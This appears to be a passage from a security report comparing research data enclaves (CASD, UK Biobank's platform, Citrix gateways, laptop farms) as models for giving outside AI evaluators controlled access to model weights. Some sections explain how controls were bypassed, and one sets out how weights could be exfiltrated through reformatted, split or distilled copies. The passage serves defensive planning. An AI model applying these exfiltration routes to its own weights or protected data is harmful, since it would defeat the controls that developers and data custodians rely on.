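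Most data producers have CASD's staff check every file before release, but a few allow automatic exports, which nobody reviews first. For those projects, the export rules matter more than the terminal, because a dishonest user could export data instead of photographing the screen. Software limits the size and frequency of exports, and the producer sets those limits. The producer may examine the files afterwards, and according to Gadouche's 2019 account, CASD keeps copies for five years. A later check can identify the person responsible, but only after the data have left.

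### Money, waiting and travel

Under CASD's rates, which date from January 2023, the box costs €37 a month at the subsidised price for research institutions and €53 otherwise. The standard package for one user, with a server and 20 checked exports, adds €253 a month at the subsidised rate. A lone researcher with one box therefore pays €3,480 a year, about 13 per cent of it for the box. Sharing a project lowers the cost per user, since a second user adds only €39 a month. In 2019 the average bill was just over €1,000 per user a year, and the consortium's members covered the operating costs that fees did not.

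The wait is harder to quantify because CASD's guide gives no delivery time for the box. Before using it, a researcher needs authorisation for the data and then has to attend a three-hour enrolment session with a ten-question quiz. CASD holds these sessions once a month and closes registration a week beforehand, so someone who just misses the deadline waits about five weeks for a session. The session now takes place by video, but the researcher still has to visit CASD's premises to give fingerprints and collect the card, and has to return if they lose it.

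The journey to enrol is long for a user in Australia or Canada, and CASD acknowledges that it can be a significant constraint. CASD tested remote enrolment in 2023 and spent 2024 working on rules that would make it as secure as enrolment in person, but the June 2026 guide still requires the visit. Gadouche describes how the need for authorisation and enrolment deterred reviewers for academic journals. The journals wanted them to check results based on confidential data, but the process could take months, and in practice no reviewer had the time. CASD responded with a trial in which a specialist agency checked the results.

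Daily work is also less flexible. Researchers must use the box on the host's premises. They can import up to 5,000 characters of text at a time through CASD's web portal, but staff must import anything else, and executable programs are not allowed. Manual exports usually take one or two working days.

CASD shows little sign of replacing the SD-Box with software. Researchers now apply for data, submit text and download approved results through the web portal on an ordinary computer, but they still need the box to see the data. Recent login changes, such as the single card for several projects, make the hardware quicker to use.

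### Terminals for a few dozen evaluators

An AI company could probably issue terminals to its outside evaluators more easily than CASD issues them to nearly 2,000 account holders. Thirty terminals at CASD's unsubsidised rate would cost about €19,000 a year. The company could inspect every site and send staff to enrol evaluators instead of making them travel. CASD offers organisations an enrolment session on their own premises for the price of three hours of staff time plus travel.

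Meta signed a contract with CASD in 2023 to give outside researchers access to Facebook data through these terminals, and another in 2024 covering up to seven projects on Instagram data. An AI company could not simply do the same with model weights, because CASD processes everything on its own premises and the company would have to hand over a copy of the weights. The company would need its own servers and terminals instead.

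At that scale, development would cost far more than the boxes. CASD won €4 million in public funding in 2011 to develop its whole service, and it now spreads its costs over hundreds of projects. A company with 30 users would do better to adapt the stripped-down terminals that manufacturers already sell for remote desktops, although CASD says that no product on the market met its requirements.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. CASD's projects last at least a year, but an evaluator may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. A five-week wait would use up that time. The company could avoid this by enrolling a group of evaluators in advance. CASD's enrolment lasts six years, and a researcher who joins a new project during that time doesn't need another card.

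CASD's 5,000-character limit on imports and its ban on executable files would also prevent much of evaluators' work. Evaluators bring large testing programs and change them as they go. The company would have to let them import code more freely, and a dedicated terminal would not make those imports safer.

The terminals would also face a more capable attacker. A state that wanted the weights might tamper with a terminal in an evaluator's office, and occasional inspection visits could miss a careful modification. Keeping the terminals in supervised rooms would reduce that risk but require more travel. Even in ordinary offices, the terminals would lack the email, web browsing and extra software found on a company laptop, the kind of device Anthropic gives to evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

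## UK Biobank in 2026: data exported through other researchers' accounts

A fingerprint reader makes it hard for researchers to let other people use their accounts. UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 British volunteers, relied on passwords and, from 2025, phone codes. In April 2026 it found some of its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace that Alibaba owns. In two of the three cases, according to the hospitals concerned, the seller was not registered on the project and used the account of a researcher who was.

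The fullest account is UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), published in June. Three of the charity's board members and two outside members of its information governance committee carried out the review, with advice from an independent risk expert. They are frank about several failures, but the review was not an outside investigation.

The system involved was UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service that the American company DNAnexus runs on servers in the UK. Researchers analyse data on the platform and then download their results as files, so it is not a pixel-only desktop. The incident is therefore evidence about shared accounts and download controls, but it provides little evidence about screen-only streaming.

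### From downloads to platform-by-default

When UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, it let them download copies. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. The data did not include names, addresses or NHS numbers. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

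The platform came later, mainly because of genome sequencing. Sequencing every volunteer produced petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, which UK Biobank says most researchers could not have downloaded or stored. When the platform opened to all researchers in September 2021, it was the only place to analyse the sequences. Researchers could still download most other data, including health outcomes and questionnaires.

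In May 2024 UK Biobank decided to end this. Under its "platform-by-default" policy, announced to researchers that July, further data would be available only on the platform, except for work the platform could not yet support, such as image analysis. UK Biobank changed its permissions system so that files supplied to any new project workspace were marked "non-downloadable". It also had DNAnexus develop a way to mark the files in thousands of existing workspaces, and that work finished in August. Projects that already held copies could keep them until their contracts ended.

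Researchers could still download the results of their analyses, and no person or program checked those files. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, noticed this before the incident. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), from March, describes UK Biobank as claiming to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking". Its *reply to smc exchange* (2026), from June, argues that the 2024 change merely swapped one download service for another. That is a little harsh, since the marks did stop researchers from downloading the supplied files directly.

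UK Biobank knew about the gap too. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep records from family doctors off the platform until output checks were in place. Diagnosis codes and other health data remained available on the platform without these checks.

### The three listings

The first warning was an email from an anonymous researcher on 14 April 2026. Over the next three days, UK Biobank's staff reviewed more than 160 Xianyu listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already get for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

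The listing in the email described tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer and obtained screenshots, which they traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had admitted using a colleague's credentials and exporting data.

Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, which gave a similar explanation. The lead researcher there said that a temporary employee had reached the platform through a registered researcher's account, exported data and offered them on Xianyu. A contractor that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained five datasets from Xianyu sellers. One was an extract of the data from this listing, and the other four contained only public statistics.

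The remaining case was still unexplained in June. A screenshot in the listing showed identifiers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital was running with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, looked at the dataset and replied that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank found that the dataset belonged to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank could not explain how identifiers from the Beijing project had ended up in the screenshot. The committee does not attribute this case to account sharing.

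The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals for information. UK Biobank could confirm itself that the data were genuine and which projects had received them. The hospitals told it who the sellers were and whose accounts they had used, and it had little opportunity to verify this. A hospital facing a ban has some reason to blame someone outside the project team. The committee also did not know what motivated the sellers or who stood to benefit.

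How the data left Second Xiangya is particularly uncertain, because that project had run for several years and still held data from when downloads were allowed. A seller could have copied records from the hospital's own computers, and the screenshots might have looked the same. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the data on the platform and then exported them. Activity logs could help settle the question, but in June UK Biobank had only begun to review archived logs going back to mid-2024, and it warned that they might be incomplete. The report gives no dates for the exports.

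Officials' early descriptions were misleading. On 23 April a minister told the House of Commons that this was a "legitimate download" by a "legitimately accredited organisation". A member of the House of Lords quoted those words five days later, in a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). If the hospitals' accounts are correct, in at least two cases an unauthorised person used a legitimate organisation's legitimate login.

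### How the download block failed

The non-downloadable mark applied only to the file itself, so a new file made from the same information did not carry it. Suppose a project's workspace contains a supplied table with one row for each participant and columns for age, sex and diagnoses. The mark prevents a researcher from downloading this table, but the researcher's analysis program must still be able to read it, or the platform would be useless. The researcher can then use the program to delete the column for sex and save the rest as a new file without the mark.

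The platform treats the new file as the researcher's own work, so the file has no mark. Researchers need to download their own work because journals require them to publish results. The platform therefore allows the download, even though the file still has a row for each participant.

Making such a copy is an ordinary part of research. The platform's Table Exporter tool writes selected fields to a plain table that other programs can read. *Work Effectively on the UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform (UKB RAP)* recommends it to people who are less comfortable typing commands. DNAnexus' *Key concepts* includes these tables among the files that users are responsible for. If a volunteer withdraws, for example, the researcher has to remove that person's records from any such copy. The committee does not name the tools the sellers used.

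The written rules did cover modified copies. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* forbids downloading data about individuals, including "any variables generated within the platform", and allows only summary results. Researchers also had to complete training before using the platform. In the UK Biobank forum thread *Is there a way to download WGS data*, one user had asked whether researchers could process genome sequences on the platform and then download them. The answer was that the contract forbade it, with no mention of a technical obstacle.

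DNAnexus monitored the platform for unusual downloads but could raise an alert only after a download had taken place. UK Biobank's own methods of looking for its data online did not detect the Xianyu listings. The independent expert concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out without the anonymous email.

File size would not have been a reliable warning. A study that searches the genome for variants linked to a disease can produce a results table with millions of rows, one for each variant, while a table of every UK Biobank participant has only half a million. To tell them apart, a checker has to open the file and work out whether each row describes a variant or a person.

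### Would MFA have stopped the sellers?

To log in, a researcher needed a platform account linked to a UK Biobank registration. DNAnexus' *Accessing the Research Analysis Platform* says that some organisations used single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's system. MFA, using a code from an app, became compulsory on 23 June 2025, according to UK Biobank's *Enable Two-Factor Authentication on UKB-RAP by Monday 23rd June*. The committee writes that UK Biobank introduced MFA after alerts about suspicious activity on the platform.

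The checks that the sellers faced depend on when they exported the data.

| Date of export | Supplied health tables | MFA required for all users |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Researchers could download most of them directly | No |
| August 2024 to June 2025 | Marked non-downloadable | No |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | Marked non-downloadable | Yes |

If UK Biobank is right that the sellers modified the data before exporting it, the exports probably took place after August 2024, because there was little need to modify it before then. A colleague's password could have been enough to log in until June 2025, after which a seller would also have needed a current code.

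Whether the code would have stopped them depends on how they got the login. The committee does not make clear whether the registered researchers lent their accounts or whether someone took their passwords without permission. The code would probably have stopped a postgraduate who had only found a written-down password. But a registered researcher who wanted to help could have read out the code, or logged in and let the other person use the computer. UK Biobank assured researchers in its announcement that no attacker could get into an account without the code, but an attacker can do so by stealing a session after login.

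An IP allowlist or a managed device would probably not have helped much either, because someone at the same hospital could have connected from the same network and perhaps used the same computer. CASD's fingerprint check would at least have required the registered researcher to be present at login.

Asking for codes more often makes it more tiresome to lend an account, because the owner has to keep supplying them, but it also inconveniences researchers who do not lend their accounts. Atkins, in *Can you please do something with the two-Factor Authentication*, complained of having to log in again while scripts were running in the background. UK Biobank's staff replied that they could not help because they did not control the platform's MFA settings or session timeouts. UK Biobank therefore cannot tighten those settings without the supplier either.

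UK Biobank also relied on institutions to report who was using the data. Each had to confirm in a compulsory annual report that everybody with access was registered. An institution could have confirmed this in good faith if it did not know that two colleagues were sharing a login.

### Tracing a screenshot to a project

UK Biobank could trace the listings because it gives each project a different set of participant numbers. In a tender document, UK Biobank calls such a number an Encoded Identifier (EID) and defines it as specific to a single approved application. The same volunteer might be number 1048213 in one project and 5530976 in another. UK Biobank can compare the numbers in a leaked table with its own records, so a screenshot of a few rows may be enough to identify the project.

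This method let UK Biobank write to three institutions by 17 April, three days after the anonymous email. UK Biobank used it again after a second anonymous report on 25 April, about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. Staff traced a screenshot in the company's public training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not conclusively link a sample dataset from the same informant to any project.

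The numbers identify only a project, and several institutions may work on one project, so UK Biobank depended on lead researchers to find out who had used which account. The numbers also can't show whether a table came from the platform or from an older download by the same project, if both used the same identifiers. A careful seller could delete or replace the numbers, and UK Biobank would then have to look for other clues in the data.

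Tracing may be more useful as a deterrent. UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the three listings, and a researcher who knows this has a good reason not to lend an account. The borrower has less to lose, particularly if they are a temporary employee with no project of their own.

### Accidental postings on GitHub

UK Biobank already had a separate problem with accidental leaks, which had grown during 2025. Journals encourage researchers to publish the code behind their results, and many use GitHub, a public website for sharing software. Some uploaded participant data along with the code. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times. These researchers were careless and were not trying to sell anything, and the leaks did not require another person's account.

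The committee blames the postings largely on copies that researchers downloaded under the old rules. Researchers cannot accidentally upload data that they do not have on their own computers. UK Biobank responded with mandatory training, penalties and daily automated scans of public sites, and it suspended a major American university's access.

Better controls on the platform would not recover copies that institutions had already downloaded. The committee reports that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024, and that about 700 of them had not confirmed that they deleted it. Roughly 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026. The committee recommended deletion audits, which may find some forgotten copies but cannot prove that none remain.

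### Closing and reopening the platform

On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, cancelled all calculations in progress and emailed 28,582 researchers. It told them to expect the platform back in early May. The committee called this timing unrealistic and recommended that the platform stay closed until an output check was in place. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects that they could no longer complete on time.

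Manual checking was the quickest option, but UK Biobank estimated that it would need about 80 full-time staff. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, so each checker would handle about 60 researchers a month, or roughly three every working day. That seems manageable if each researcher submits one small table, but less so if they submit dozens of genetic results files.

UK Biobank had already started buying an automated system in February 2026 that will hold outgoing files in an airlock and use an AI "decision engine" to check whether they contain participant data. According to the committee's summary, the system will be introduced in early 2027, but according to its detailed timetable, the decision engine will be ready between April and June of that year.

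The charity's chief executive wrote in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that, in the meantime, the platform would reopen in phases from September, at first with no downloads of results. Manual checking with limited capacity would follow later in the year. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that data would leave only through an airlock and that similar controls would cover uploads from untrusted sources. The charity had also stopped accepting requests for new exemptions by 1 July, according to its *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026).

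The platform did not reopen on schedule, and in mid-September researchers were still asking when they could return. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what researchers can take off the platform, but does not announce that downloads have resumed.

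A size limit like the one on CASD's automatic exports would be simpler to build, but the committee's nine recommendations don't include one. Genes & Health's *Requesting data out of the TRE* allows exports of very large text files after staff review them. For UK Biobank, a useful limit would have to be low, because a table with an identifier and ten diagnosis codes for each of 500,000 people takes up only about 30 megabytes, and less when compressed. Many legitimate genetic results are larger than that.

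The committee is too optimistic in expecting that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once output checking is in place. A competent check should catch a plain table of participants, which is what the sellers appear to have exported, but a more determined user could hide records in the last digits of a results table or in the pixels of a chart. The committee itself notes that someone could also train an AI model on participant data and later prompt it to reproduce the data. Genes & Health rejects binary files (files not readable as text) because its staff cannot review them. This rule would block most AI models in their usual format, but a user can convert a binary file into text.

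### Modified copies of model weights

An evaluator who can read a model's weights could get around a download block in much the same way. The company might mark the original weights as non-downloadable, but the evaluator's program has to read them to retrain the model or examine its calculations. The program could then save them in another format, round the numbers or split them among several files. The company can reduce this risk by offering tools that run and measure the model without giving the evaluator's program the weights, but these tools may not support every test.

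Comparing outgoing files with the original model would catch only the simplest copies. Retraining can change the weights throughout a model while leaving most of its abilities intact. An evaluator could also train a smaller model to imitate the larger one. The smaller model would contain none of the original weights but might be valuable to a competitor.

The amount of data exported matters much more for model weights than for patient records. Disclosing even one person's medical history is serious, whereas someone stealing a model generally needs nearly all of its weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, thousands of times more than the table of diagnoses. A cap on outgoing data, which Anthropic uses, can therefore obstruct the theft of a full model while allowing the export of ordinary results. It gives less protection against the export of a small imitation of the model.

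An AI company would also have far fewer outputs to check. With 30 evaluators, it could have a person review every file, which would be very expensive for UK Biobank. But the reviewer would have a harder job than spotting rows of patient data. Evaluators who study a model's internal calculations legitimately produce long lists of numbers, and the reviewer could not easily tell whether a list contained measurements or part of the weights.

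## Stolen Citrix sessions and hosted laptops: how login, device and location checks failed

In 2023, criminals broke into Boeing's parts business without a password or a login code by taking over sessions that legitimate users had already opened. They exploited Citrix Bleed, a flaw in a gateway made by Citrix. When UK Biobank made phone codes compulsory in 2025, it still assured researchers that no attacker could get into an account without one. In a series of frauds, people working for North Korea have held jobs at American companies by operating company laptops from abroad, which let them pass checks on device and location too. The named victims are companies rather than TREs, but many TREs use the same kinds of check.

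### How a stolen token gets past MFA

NetScaler, the Citrix product involved, is a gateway to an organisation's desktops and applications. The user's browser stores the session token in a small file called a cookie and sends it with each request. The gateway keeps a record of valid tokens in its memory, and anyone who presents a valid token gets access to its session.

Until Citrix fixed CVE-2023-4966, a flaw in its gateway, an attacker could send the gateway a malformed request and receive part of its memory in reply. If that part contained the session token of a researcher who had logged in with a password and a phone code, the attacker could use the token from another computer to continue the session. The attacker would not need a code, because the researcher had already supplied one. Using a hardware key instead of the phone would not have prevented this, since the attacker never went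 through the login page.

The fullest official account is *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI and Australian authorities, using details Boeing volunteered. Affiliates of LockBit, a criminal group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment, used the Citrix Bleed flaw to enter Boeing Distribution, which runs its systems separately from the rest of the company. Attackers could use a hijacked session to collect more passwords and move to other systems. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by August 2023, more than a month before Citrix disclosed it on 10 October. The incident response firm Mandiant also saw attacks on professional services, technology and government organisations, according to Security Affairs' *Citrix provides additional measures to address Citrix Bleed*.

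In June 2025 Citrix fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-5777, known as CitrixBleed 2, which could let an attacker read valid tokens from the gateway's memory. At the time, Help Net Security's *Critical Citrix NetScaler bug fixed, upgrade ASAP! (CVE-2025-5777)* reported no sign that anyone was exploiting it. Attackers later did, and Greig (2026), in *US, UK warn of exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day bugs*, attributes hundreds of breaches to the two flaws together.

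### What organisations had to do besides patching

Citrix's update stopped a gateway from leaking more tokens but did not cancel those it had already leaked. An attacker who had copied a token could still use it after the organisation installed the update, until the session ended. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, wrote in a post reported by SC Media that many organisations failed to end their sessions after patching Citrix Bleed, and that attackers then got in with tokens stolen earlier.

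For CitrixBleed 2, NHS England told organisations that they must end all active sessions, including remote desktop connections, after updating every appliance in a group. The order matters because an appliance that still had the flaw could leak new tokens as users logged back in. Ending sessions causes little disruption for a TRE, since researchers only have to log in again and perhaps redo some unsaved work.

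In 2023 CISA also asked organisations to isolate their gateways and search for intruders, and suggested changing the passwords of accounts that could be reached through the gateways. One warning sign was a user who appeared to be connecting from two distant places. CISA advised checking whether the gateway recorded changes of network address. Without that record, a hijacked session could look like that of a researcher who had logged in properly.

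### More gateway flaws in 2026

Attackers have exploited several more NetScaler flaws in 2026, and they gained much more than a token from the later ones. In March they began using CVE-2026-3055, which also exposed the gateway's memory, according to TechRadar's *Critical Citrix NetScaler flaw gets official patch warning from CISA*. NCSC New Zealand's *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway products* covers a group of flaws that includes another memory leak.

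By early September attackers were using CVE-2026-19490, which lets someone without an account bypass the login, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026). NHS England's *Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Vulnerability (CVE-2026-19490)* describes further exploitation as "almost certain".

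The most serious attacks came to light at the end of that month. Citrix disclosed eight flaws, and attackers were already using two of them, CVE-2026-88771 and CVE-2026-88772, to run their own programs on the gateway. *Assume compromise* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Mandiant had found dozens of hacked organisations in North America and Europe, including in government and education. The attacks had begun at least three weeks before Citrix released a fix. Some Dutch hospitals took their gateways offline, which cut patients off from online portals. *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (Jones, 2026) says the attackers were suspected of links to a state and were possibly engaged in espionage, but Whittaker wrote two days later that nobody yet knew who they were.

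An attacker who can run programs on the gateway controls the machine that checks passwords, codes and tokens, so MFA offers little protection, however strong it is. Jones (2026) explains in *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification* that an update may not remove an intruder, so organisations need to look for one before they install it. CISA asked organisations that suspected a break-in to preserve the evidence before updating, because the update could make the attack harder to trace.

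Prompt patching did not keep gateways safe for long. *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 5 October that attackers were using another flaw, CVE-2026-88779, against fully updated gateways. Four days later, *Citrix Urges Immediate Patching of Critical NetScaler Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further critical flaw, CVE-2026-107406, that could let an attacker run programs.

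Research data services including the UK Data Service's SecureLab and the NORC Data Enclave in the United States have used Citrix software for their remote desktops. NetScaler is a separate product, so these two services did not necessarily have a vulnerable one. Mandiant did not name the educational organisations it found, so it is unclear whether any of them ran a TRE. The Data Safe Haven displays its desktops through Guacamole, which avoids the NetScaler flaws, but any gateway open to the internet could have similar ones.

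An IP allowlist helps a good deal if a firewall in front of the gateway enforces it, because an attacker on an unlisted network then cannot send the malformed request. This would probably have been a better defence against Citrix Bleed than MFA. The allowlist is weaker if the gateway itself checks the address, because the gateway may process part of the request before refusing it. It also fails if the attacker already controls a computer on a listed network, which is more likely at a large university with many computers.

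The other controls in a TRE limit what a thief can do with a stolen session. The thief gets the researcher's remote desktop, but the clipboard and file transfer are still blocked, so the thief has to copy data from the screen or request an export in the researcher's name. Someone who controls the gateway may be able to reach the network behind it, where these limits might not apply.

### Laptop farms

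In the North Korean frauds, a worker applies for a remote job at an American company under a stolen or borrowed identity. The company hires the supposed American and posts a laptop to an address in the United States. Someone there, whom prosecutors call a facilitator, keeps the laptop on and connected and sets it up so the worker can operate it from abroad. The fraud does not depend on a flaw in the gateway. A home with several of these laptops is called a laptop farm. In two cases described in HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme*, the employers believed their new staff lived where the laptops were.

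The table lists some of the main prosecutions since mid-2025. The figures come from the Justice Department, some of them as reported in National Law Review's *DOJ's Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026) and CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

| Defendants | US companies affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | 102 months in prison (July 2025) |
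| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | 60 months in prison (2026) |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | 108 and 92 months in prison (April 2026) |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate schemes | Almost 70 in total | 18 months in prison each (May 2026) |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | More than 70 | Charged and arrested (October 2026) |

Chapman ran her laptop farm at home. Fortune (2025) describes photographs from a 2023 raid that show laptops labeled with the name of each company and the matching stolen identity. The Justice Department estimated the scheme's revenue at more than $17 million, including $176,850 in fees for Chapman. Didenko sold stolen American identities to the workers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

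In its most recent announcement, on 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) said it had charged 14 people, including Bostelle and Pena, over a scheme that ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and earned around $3 million. It also said that in late September the FBI had searched or taken other action at more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices. The department did not say whether the charges and the Texas operation were connected (Greig, 2026). The practice has continued despite earlier enforcement. In June 2025 the department announced that the FBI had taken about 200 computers in an operation across 16 states, and in November 2025 it announced five guilty pleas from people involved in North Korean fraud.

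The Texas seizures averaged fewer than five devices per home. Neighbours might not notice so few laptops, and each employer sees only the one it sent. Companies would have to compare delivery addresses with one another to discover that supposedly unrelated employees shared a house.

North Korean workers take these jobs mainly for the wages, but the Justice Department says that they have also stolen sensitive data and used it for extortion. Prosecutors alleged that a worker in the Wangs' scheme took export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

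### What the checks verified

The login, device and location checks failed for different reasons in the two cases. The table assumes that every victim had all three, though the public accounts do not describe the checks each one had in place.

| Check | What it verified | How a session thief passed it | How a laptop farm passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with MFA | Someone had the password and the second factor | The real user had already logged in | The worker had a genuine account, and the facilitator could supply a code or touch a key |
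| Managed device | The organisation's own computer was connecting | The gateway accepted the token without checking the device again | The laptop was the organisation's own |
| IP address | The connection came from an accepted network | The gateway accepted connections from any address | The laptop was at a real American address |

Login, device and location checks do not identify the person at the keyboard. This matters less in an office, where colleagues can see who is using the computer. Remote work removes that safeguard, and few employers replaced it.

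Blocking new software on managed devices would make some laptop farms harder to run. But the FBI also seized KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) devices, which control a computer through its display and keyboard ports. The computer may treat a KVM device as an ordinary monitor and keyboard, so a ban on installing software does not stop it. The organisation could restrict which accessories its laptops accept, but some KVM devices can imitate common accessories.

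A laptop farm would add a second remote connection to the one a TRE already uses. The TRE's server would send the screen image to an approved laptop in an approved country, and the laptop would relay it to someone elsewhere. The TRE could block copying over the first connection but would have no control over the second. The person at the far end could record everything on the screen, and the session would appear in the TRE's logs as an approved researcher's.

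A narrow IP allowlist would hinder a laptop farm more than a broad one. A farm in the right country passes the country-wide lists that some TREs use, and the Justice Department reports that the workers also used VPNs and other relays to appear to be in the United States. If the list allows only one university's network, the facilitator would need to keep the laptop on campus or connect it through the university's VPN. The Alan Turing Institute doesn't allow VPN access for Tier 3 projects, so a facilitator would have to hide the equipment in a restricted room.

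### Stronger logins, bound tokens and shorter sessions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for logins to federal systems, and many other organisations follow them. The current edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the fourth (2025), defines three levels of assurance for logins. The middle level requires two factors. Services at that level must offer at least one method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into logging in to a fake website, and federal agencies must require their staff and contractors to use such a method. At the highest level, everyone must use a phishing-resistant method, and it must rely on a secret key that cannot be copied off the device.

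A phishing-resistant key contains a secret that never leaves it. When the user logs in, the key signs a challenge from the website with this secret. The signature is valid only for that site's real address, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. NIST does not count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because a user can type them into the wrong site. The six-digit codes at NHS England's SDE and the app codes at UK Biobank therefore do not qualify.

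Replacing those codes with keys would protect better against stolen passwords. It would also make an account harder to lend, since the owner would have to hand over the key or be there to use it. It would not have stopped Citrix Bleed, because the attackers stole sessions after users had logged in. It would not stop a laptop farm either, because an employer that posts a laptop to the wrong person will probably post the key to the same address, and the facilitator can press it when asked.

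Binding the token to a device addresses Citrix Bleed more directly. The user's computer creates a secret key in a protected chip, and the server regularly requires fresh proof that the session is still on that computer. A thief with only a copied token cannot supply the proof, so the token soon stops working. The gateway and the user's browser or client program have to support this. Binding would be of limited use against the attacks of September 2026, because an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to switch off the check or add their own device. On a laptop farm, the check would pass because the protected chip is in the laptop that the company sent.

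A second check behind the gateway would help more against those intruders. The Data Safe Haven already makes researchers log in again on the remote desktop. This is inconvenient, but a stolen gateway token may then lead only to another login screen, unless the attacker can join a desktop where the researcher is already working. An intruder on the gateway could still record the password as the researcher typed it, so for stronger protection the second login would need its own key and would have to run on a system that the gateway does not control.

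Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token remains useful. At the middle level, NIST recommends that users log in again at least once every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity. At the highest level, it requires a new login at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity. These limits would reduce the harm from forgotten sessions, but an attacker could still use a stolen token for up to 12 hours, even at the highest level. While the gateway still has the flaw, the attacker can also steal a new token whenever the old one expires.

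Researchers would object to frequent logins that interrupted their calculations, as did the UK Biobank user who complained about running scripts. CASD lets calculations continue on the server while the terminal is locked. A host that does the same can keep sessions short without interrupting anyone's work. On a laptop farm, shorter sessions only mean that the facilitator has to help more often.

### Checking who is at the keyboard

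Employers can hold video calls with remote staff and compare the person's face with an identity document. This should catch a worker who uses someone's identity without their knowledge, but it works less well when that person is cooperating. According to Greig, the FBI warned in an October 2026 notice that North Korean workers were paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and verify false identities. If the employer has only ever seen the paid stand-in, repeated calls will not reveal that someone else is doing the work.

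A better check would test whether the person on camera does the work. Staff at a TRE could call without notice and ask the researcher to explain the code on screen or make a small change to the analysis while they watch. A paid stand-in would struggle with this, particularly in specialised research. However, the calls would take up skilled staff time, and someone could still coach the stand-in during them. There seems to be little evidence on how often such calls catch anyone.

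Enrolment in person makes it much harder to use a stolen identity. At NIST's highest level for proving identity, which is separate from its levels for logins, the applicant attends in person and gives a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or a photograph. CASD's enrolment is similar. But according to the FBI notice, the workers also paid Americans to submit fingerprints. Someone who agrees to enrol under their own name will pass, because the document and the fingerprint are both theirs.

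CASD also requires the fingerprint at every login, so a paid stand-in would have to come to the terminal each time. That isn't much of an obstacle for someone who already looks after a laptop all day. The terminal's location at a research institution is a better protection, because colleagues may notice unfamiliar equipment. A fraudster would need a real researcher with an approved project, who would risk losing their career and going to prison.

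UK Biobank had far too many researchers to know them all, so it relied on their institutions instead. An AI company that lets only 30 outside evaluators work with its model weights could meet each of them, speak to their previous colleagues and discuss the results with them every week. A stand-in would need to understand the work almost as well as the evaluator to get through months of these discussions.

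## How much information can leave through the screen

An approved user can still let someone else photograph the screen, so information can leave without anyone copying the file. In May 2025 Ko Yi-ping, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, opened a file of trade secrets at home over a remote connection, and a former colleague photographed it.

Pixel-only streaming slows theft but does not prevent it. The thief gets only images and has to convert them back into text or numbers. The protection it gives depends mostly on the size of the secret.

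### Photographs of trade secrets and customer records

The former colleague, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. According to the news site Domino Theory, Chen had done much the same in August 2023, when another engineer, Wu Ping-chun, opened a file on a work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Prosecutors said Chen wanted details of TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines.

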